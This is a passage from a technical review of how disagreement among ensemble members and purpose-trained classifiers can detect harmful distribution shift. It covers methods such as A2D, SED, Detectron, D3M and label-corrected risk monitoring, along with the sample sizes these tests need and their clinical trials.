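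A reward that affected only the inputs the ensemble gets wrong would avoid the problem. To check whether the reward did this, Abe and colleagues compared each ensemble trained with it to one trained normally. The normal ensemble was right on most of the test images where the reward had produced a lot of diversity. They also predicted that large networks trained to predict a number could benefit from the reward, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Their experiments confirmed this.

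Dereka and colleagues report a similar tradeoff on ImageNet for an existing method called adaptive diversity promoting. The method lowered the correlation between members from 0.94 to 0.81 but raised their average error from 25.4% to 34.6%. The ensemble's error stayed at about 25%.

Training can also produce disagreement unrelated to what the members have learned. In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that training all members together to minimise the loss of their average gave lower accuracy than training them separately, for all eight ImageNet architectures they tried. Accuracy fell from 68.1% to 62.7% for ResNet-18 and from 56.3% to 42.7% for SqueezeNet.

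They traced the failure to members that shift their outputs in opposite directions. If the correct value is 10, members that predict 13 and 7 have the correct average but a large spread. The loss does not penalize this, but the shifts stop cancelling on new data. The spread of such an ensemble is high even on familiar inputs, so it would make a poor baseline for detecting shifted data.

### Disagreement only where it is useful

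Other methods reward disagreement only on certain inputs. Agree to Disagree, or A2D, trains the members to fit the labelled data and to differ on unlabelled data from another distribution. If two members give probabilities $p$ and $q$ to the class that one of them predicts, the penalty on an unlabelled input is

$$-\ln\left[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\right].$$

The disagreement loss is 1.71 when both members give the same class a probability of 0.9, but 0.20 when one gives it 0.9 and the other 0.1. The method needs suitable unlabelled data, and its computation grows with the square of the number of members because it compares every pair.

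Rubinstein and colleagues developed Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED) to remove both limits. It applies the A2D penalty to the ordinary training images but weights each image by the ensemble's loss on it, which pushes the members apart mainly on hard images. Each training step compares only one random pair of members.

The table compares five-member ensembles that all use the same frozen pretrained network. The last column shows how well disagreement separates OpenImages-O from ordinary ImageNet images. The disagreement score is the highest probability that any member gives to a class, summed over all classes.

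| How the members differ | Accuracy on ImageNet | Distinct classes predicted, ImageNet | Distinct classes predicted, OpenImages-O | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | 85.5% | 1.05 | 1.23 | 0.589 |
| Seed and training settings | 85.5% | 1.04 | 1.33 | 0.889 |
| A2D | 85.2% | 1.11 | 1.91 | 0.939 |
| SED | 82.9% | 1.36 | 4.11 | 0.941 |

Disagreement rises most clearly in the SED ensemble, but SED lowers accuracy by 2.6 points. A2D detects the unknown classes almost as well and lowers accuracy by only 0.3 points, though the number of distinct classes rises much less.

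The benefit over simpler methods is modest. A single network's confidence already reaches an AUC of 0.909 on OpenImages-O, and averaging the probabilities of members with different training settings gives 0.923 without reducing accuracy.

Rubinstein and colleagues also picked the SED ensemble in the table because it detected unknown classes best on the test datasets themselves. A user who doesn't know what the shifted data will look like couldn't choose the penalty strength this way, so the figures are probably optimistic.

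That choice matters because a strong penalty can make the ensemble a very poor classifier. The SED ensemble that was best at detecting corrupted images was only 1.0% accurate. Its members predicted five different classes for practically every image, including the undamaged ones, so the number of distinct classes couldn't rise on corrupted images, although the score based on probabilities still rose a little. Such an ensemble could serve only as a detector alongside a separate classifier.

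A gentler setting avoids most of the loss. One SED ensemble was still 85.3% accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions, its accuracy was 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for a single network. Abe and colleagues found that rewarding disagreement hurts large networks. SED's results may differ because it gives very little weight to images that the ensemble already classifies confidently and correctly, which are the images where Abe and colleagues located the harm. Another difference is that SED trained only the last two layers of a pretrained network.

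Training every network from scratch with different seeds was enough to produce a clear rise in disagreement on ObjectNet, without making any member less accurate. Fine-tuned copies of one network each need at least their own random head, which doesn't reduce accuracy either. Training members explicitly to disagree makes the rise much steeper, but the best results so far came with lower accuracy or relied on a penalty strength chosen on the test data.

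## Monitors that watch disagreement in use

A monitor that raises an alarm when disagreement rises has to distinguish a real rise from chance variation, usually from a limited batch of unlabelled inputs. The batch size needed depends on the size of the rise.

### How many inputs a test needs

Suppose two networks disagree on a share $p_0$ of in-distribution inputs, known precisely from a large held-out set, and on a share $p_1$ after a shift. In a batch of $n$ inputs, the observed disagreement rate varies around the true rate $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To limit false alarms to 5%, the alarm threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above $p_0$. To catch 80% of shifted batches, it must also lie 0.842 standard deviations below $p_1$. Both conditions hold when

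$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

A monitor needs about 820 inputs to detect a rise in disagreement from 5% to 7%, with the threshold at about 6.3%. It needs only about 96 to detect a rise from 5% to 11.4%, which the agreement line predicts for CIFAR-10.1. The number needed grows quickly if only some of the inputs come from the new source, because the familiar ones dilute the rise.

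| Share of inputs from the new source | Overall disagreement rate | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.4% | 96 |
| Half | 8.2% | 340 |
| A tenth | 5.6% | 7,500 |

The formula assumes independent inputs, but networks that disagree on one image of a patient will often disagree on that patient's other images. With ten images per patient and a correlation of 0.5 between disagreements on images of the same patient, the variance of the observed rate is $1+9\times0.5=5.5$ times as large. Detecting the rise from 5% to 7% would then take about 4,500 images from 450 patients, instead of 820 images.

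The 5% false-alarm rate also applies to a single test. Testing 20 separate batches gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing changes, and testing weekly for a year gives a 93% chance. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.25% for each of the 20 tests keeps the total within 5%, but detecting the rise in disagreement from 5% to 7% then takes about 1,700 inputs per test.

A large enough batch will reveal even a tiny rise in disagreement, including one on inputs that the model still classifies well, so collecting more inputs doesn't help determine whether the shift is harmful.

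### Detectron

Waiting for ensemble members to diverge works poorly if they all learned the same shortcut or started from the same pretrained network. Newer monitors search for models that fit the training data about as well as the deployed model but disagree with it as much as possible on the new inputs. If the search finds a lot of disagreement, the deployed model's answers on those inputs depend on choices that the training data didn't determine.

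Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) developed a test of this kind, called Detectron, in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*.

1. Take the deployed classifier $f$, its labelled training data and a small batch of $n$ unlabelled new inputs.
2. Train another classifier of the same type to predict the correct labels on the training data and to differ from $f$ on the new inputs.
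3. Remove the new inputs on which the two classifiers disagree, and train a further classifier to differ from $f$ on the rest. Continue until there are five classifiers or no inputs left.
4. Calculate the share of the new inputs on which at least one of these classifiers disagrees with $f$. This is the test statistic.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on 100 random batches of $n$ held-out inputs from the original distribution. Raise an alarm if the statistic for the new batch is higher than 95% of these baseline values.

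For an input $x$ and $C$ classes, the loss that rewards disagreement is

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\neq f(x)}\ln g_c(x),$$

where $g_c(x)$ is the probability that the new classifier gives to class $c$. With ten classes, the loss is 4.61 if the classifier gives 91% to the class that $f$ chose and 1% to each of the others. It reaches its minimum of 2.20 when the classifier gives nothing to that class and spreads its probability evenly over the other nine.

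Each input in a batch of $n$ new inputs has a weight of $1/(n+1)$, compared with 1 for a training example. Disagreeing on all 50 inputs in a batch therefore counts for 50/51, slightly less than one extra correct answer on the training data. Training also stops early if performance on held-out data falls by more than 5%.

The baseline matters because a flexible network can learn to disagree even on familiar inputs. In a test with 100 images, the gap between disagreement rates on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10 was largest after about 50 training batches. With much longer training, both rates approached 100% and the gap vanished.

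The baseline also controls false alarms. If the new inputs come from the original distribution, their statistic is like any other baseline value, so it exceeds 95% of them about 5% of the time. Ginsberg and colleagues also proved a theorem about a classifier that has learned to disagree on some new inputs and is then tested on $n$ further inputs from each distribution. If the distributions are the same, the chance of more disagreements on the new inputs is at most

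$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n}\right),$$

which is 41% for $n=10$. By symmetry, each set is equally likely to have more disagreements, and the subtracted term is the smallest possible chance of a tie. A probability above this limit therefore proves that the distributions differ. But Detectron has too few new inputs to set some aside, so it measures disagreement on the same inputs it trained on, which the theorem doesn't cover.

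Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on CIFAR-10.1, tissue images from Camelyon17 and heart disease records from different countries. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs that each method detected at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first two methods use an ordinary deep ensemble without training it to disagree.

| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 | Heart disease |
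|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 23 / 40 / 74 | 10 / 11 / 13 | 2 / 0 / 32 |
| Ensemble total uncertainty | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 | 13 / 32 / 64 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 | 24 / 57 / 82 |
| Detectron, total uncertainty | 35 / 56 / 92 | 97 / 100 / 100 | 45 / 88 / 100 |

On CIFAR-10.1, ordinary ensemble disagreement did nearly as well as Detectron with 50 images. It scored 74%, in the same range as the 62% calculated above for two networks whose disagreement rises from 5% to 11.4%.

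Camelyon17 shows why the search can be worthwhile. Ordinary disagreement detected the new hospital in only 13% of batches of 50, while Detectron detected it in 97% of batches of 10. The training data evidently allowed different predictions on much of the new hospital's tissue, but the ordinary members made similar ones. Agreement did better on Camelyon17 in experiments by Baek and colleagues, whose networks differed in architecture as well as seed. The ordinary ensemble's total uncertainty detected the shift in 82% of batches of 50, so the members' confidence changed even though their disagreement barely did.

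The comparison on heart disease is less fair, because Detectron used decision trees there and the ordinary ensemble used neural networks.

Accuracy fell under all three shifts, so these experiments can't show whether Detectron also flags harmless shifts. Some evidence suggests that the disagreements it finds correspond to errors. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, accuracy on the images where all the classifiers still agreed rose with each added classifier, so the images they had removed were disproportionately misclassified. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the training data constrain the type of model too loosely. Disagreement would then be easy to find on familiar inputs too, which would raise the baseline.

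### D3M

Detectron needs the training data and has to train new classifiers for every batch it checks. A hospital may not be allowed to keep the training records, and a small device may lack the computing power. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a three-stage method that does all its training before deployment.

1. **Train.** Fit a network whose last layer outputs a normal distribution for each class's score instead of a single number. The deployed model's prediction is the class with the highest average probability under these distributions.
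2. **Calibrate.** Take a batch of held-out inputs and draw 5,000 sets of scores for it. Convert each set into probabilities, draw a class for every input from them, and calculate how often these classes differ from the deployed model's predictions. Record the highest of the 5,000 disagreement rates. Repeat this for 1,000 batches.
3. **Deploy.** Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs, and raise an alarm if it is in the top 5% or 10% of the recorded values, depending on the chosen false-alarm rate.

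D3M takes the maximum over many draws instead of running Detectron's search. Only the last layer varies, so the sampled predictions mostly agree with the deployed model. Nguyen and colleagues therefore draw each class at random from the probabilities instead of taking the most likely one, so the statistic partly measures the uncertainty of a single network. Suppose all 5,000 sets of scores were identical, with no disagreement between models. If the network's top class had a probability of 90% on each of 50 inputs, the maximum would typically be about 28%. At 80%, it would be about 42%. A D3M alarm could therefore come entirely from inputs that lower the network's confidence.

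The theoretical guarantees apply to an idealised two-class version of the method that searches all models whose error on the original distribution is below some limit. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed model more often on the new data than on the original data. For shifts that aren't harmful in this sense, the false-alarm rate is at most the chosen level plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. With enough inputs, the method is likely to detect a harmful shift, provided that the highest disagreement rate among these models is greater on the new data than on the original data.

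That condition can fail. Suppose one model disagrees with the deployed model on 2% of the original inputs and 6% of the new ones, while another disagrees on 8% and 5%. The first model's increase makes the shift harmful by the definition, but the maximum disagreement falls from 8% to 6%, so the monitor raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in such cases the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however many inputs arrive. A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely, because it leaves fewer models within the error limit. Also, disagreement as used in the definition corresponds to lost accuracy only under further assumptions, including that the correct answers for given inputs don't change.

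The next table gives the percentage of shifted batches that D3M detected.

| Data | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs | 200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40 | 45 | 74 | 91 | 99 |
| Camelyon17 | 89 | 93 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Heart disease | 38 | 25 | 69 | 93 | 99 |

These rates are close to Detectron's on the images, but they probably make D3M look better than it is. The experiments allowed D3M a 10% false-alarm rate, while the detection rates listed for the other methods are identical to those Ginsberg and colleagues published with 5% allowed. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the shifts, and counted only training runs with a false-alarm rate below 10% on familiar data. Results still varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points for batches of 20 heart patients.

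The most useful experiment for separating harmful shifts from harmless ones used records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no performance on patients from each half-year between 2018 and 2021. D3M raised few alarms on these patients, and fewer than the competing methods did. In a second test, the model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52, and the test batches contained a growing share of patients over 85. Performance dropped markedly, and D3M and the other methods all detected the shift.

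D3M's advantage was therefore that it raised no alarm when the model still worked. The evidence for this comes from one harmless shift in one dataset, and a check of the patients' ages would have caught the harmful shift. The records were also historical, so nobody had to act on an alarm.

### A monitor for brain-haemorrhage software

Hospitals often can't inspect the inner workings of the software they buy, so they can't retrain it or sample its last layer. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for one such product, an FDA-cleared tool that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans. They trained five networks with different architectures to do the same task, using 18,370 public scans, and counted how many agreed with the product on each new scan.

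They tested this on 2,919 labelled CT studies from their own institution, Stanford.

| Networks' agreement with the product | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Disagreement flagged 77% of the product's errors, but it also flagged nearly half of all scans. The other 138 errors are the most worrying, because unanimous agreement could reassure a radiologist about a wrong result. Of these, 117 appear to be missed haemorrhages, since the counts match the dataset's 1,315 haemorrhages only when grouped by the product's prediction. Fang and colleagues found that these scans mostly showed very faint bleeding or features that resemble it, which both the networks and the product misclassified.

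To limit unnecessary reviews, Fang and colleagues set stricter alert thresholds. They flagged a scan if the product reported a haemorrhage and at most two of the five networks agreed with it, or if the product reported none and all five networks disagreed. They then resampled the studies to imitate wards with different rates of haemorrhage, and assumed that radiologists would correct every error among the flagged scans. The table gives the relative improvement in accuracy and the percentage of scans that radiologists would review unnecessarily.

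| Share of patients with a haemorrhage | Product reports bleeding: improvement | Product reports bleeding: needless reviews | Product reports none: improvement | Product reports none: needless reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The alerts help much less when the product reports no bleeding and few patients are bleeding. The product is then right about 98% of the time, so the networks have few errors to find. A threshold that works in one ward may therefore waste time in another, even with the same product and networks.

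Although the product is in clinical use, this evidence comes from scans the hospital had already collected and labelled. It shows how often the networks would have flagged errors, but not how radiologists would have responded to the alerts. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over weeks or months to detect a shift, but their experiments assess each scan separately.

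### Adding a few labels

Any monitor that uses only disagreement will miss unanimous errors like these. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, propose using a small number of true labels to correct disagreement. In their experiments, the monitor receives 15 unlabelled inputs and one labelled input at each step, and a second model predicts labels for all of them.

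For a classifier judged by its error rate, let $D_U$ be the disagreement rate between the deployed model and the second model on the unlabelled inputs, $D_L$ their disagreement rate on the labelled ones, and $E_L$ the deployed model's error rate on the labelled ones. The estimate of the error rate is

$$\eta D_U+\left(E_L-\eta D_L\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the unlabelled inputs. On average, $D_U$ and $D_L$ are equal if both sets of inputs come from the same distribution, so they cancel and leave the true error rate, however poor the second model is.

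Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of inputs, but share so many mistakes that the deployed model is wrong on 30%. With $\eta=1$, the unlabelled inputs contribute 10 points on average and the correction adds the other 20. If the models instead disagree on 30% of inputs but the deployed model is wrong on only 10%, the correction subtracts 20 points. The labels correct for both shared mistakes and harmless disagreement. They also reveal changes in outcomes, which no monitor based on inputs alone can detect.

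The unlabelled inputs reduce the noise in the estimate more when disagreement follows error more closely. Suppose the deployed model is wrong on 30% of inputs, and the second model disagrees with it on two thirds of those and nowhere else. With the best value of $\eta$, about 0.82, the variance of the estimate at each step falls from 0.21 to 0.095. If disagreement were unrelated to error, the best value would be zero and the method would use only the labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate $\eta$ from earlier steps, so the monitor relies less on a second model that turns out to be uninformative.

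The alarm sounds when a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. The bound is valid at all steps at once, so the limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the whole monitoring period, unlike the 5% limit in the repeated tests above. However, the main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over that period. The guarantee needs no assumption about the quality of either model. Monitors without labels can offer a similar guarantee only if they assume something about the errors of the model that supplies the missing labels, and that assumption is hard to check without labels.

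In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images. The deployed model's average error passed the limit at step 600, and their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760. A monitor that used only the labelled inputs raised it at about step 800, and one without labels did not raise it during the experiment. In another experiment, a small language model received harder questions from step 200 onwards, and its average error passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for labels alone. A better second model shortened the average alarm time, which was 450 steps with GPT-4.1 and 509 with a much smaller model.

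The unlabelled inputs shortened the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second, so detection still depends mostly on the labels. Relying more on the unlabelled inputs, by using a larger $\eta$, widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the confidence bound and cancels some of the gain.

Zhang and colleagues also used the deployed model as the second model, so that it supplied its own labels. A model never disagrees with itself, so they replaced the error rate with a squared loss that depends on the model's confidence. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone. On this shift, a single network's confidence was again about as useful as a comparison with another network.

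The correction works only if the labelled inputs are a random sample of the stream. If doctors check only the scans that look suspicious, $D_L$ will differ systematically from $D_U$ and the estimate will be biased. The labels must also arrive in time. If a model predicts death within 14 days, a patient's survival is known only after those 14 days, so even a perfect correction would lag two weeks behind the shift.
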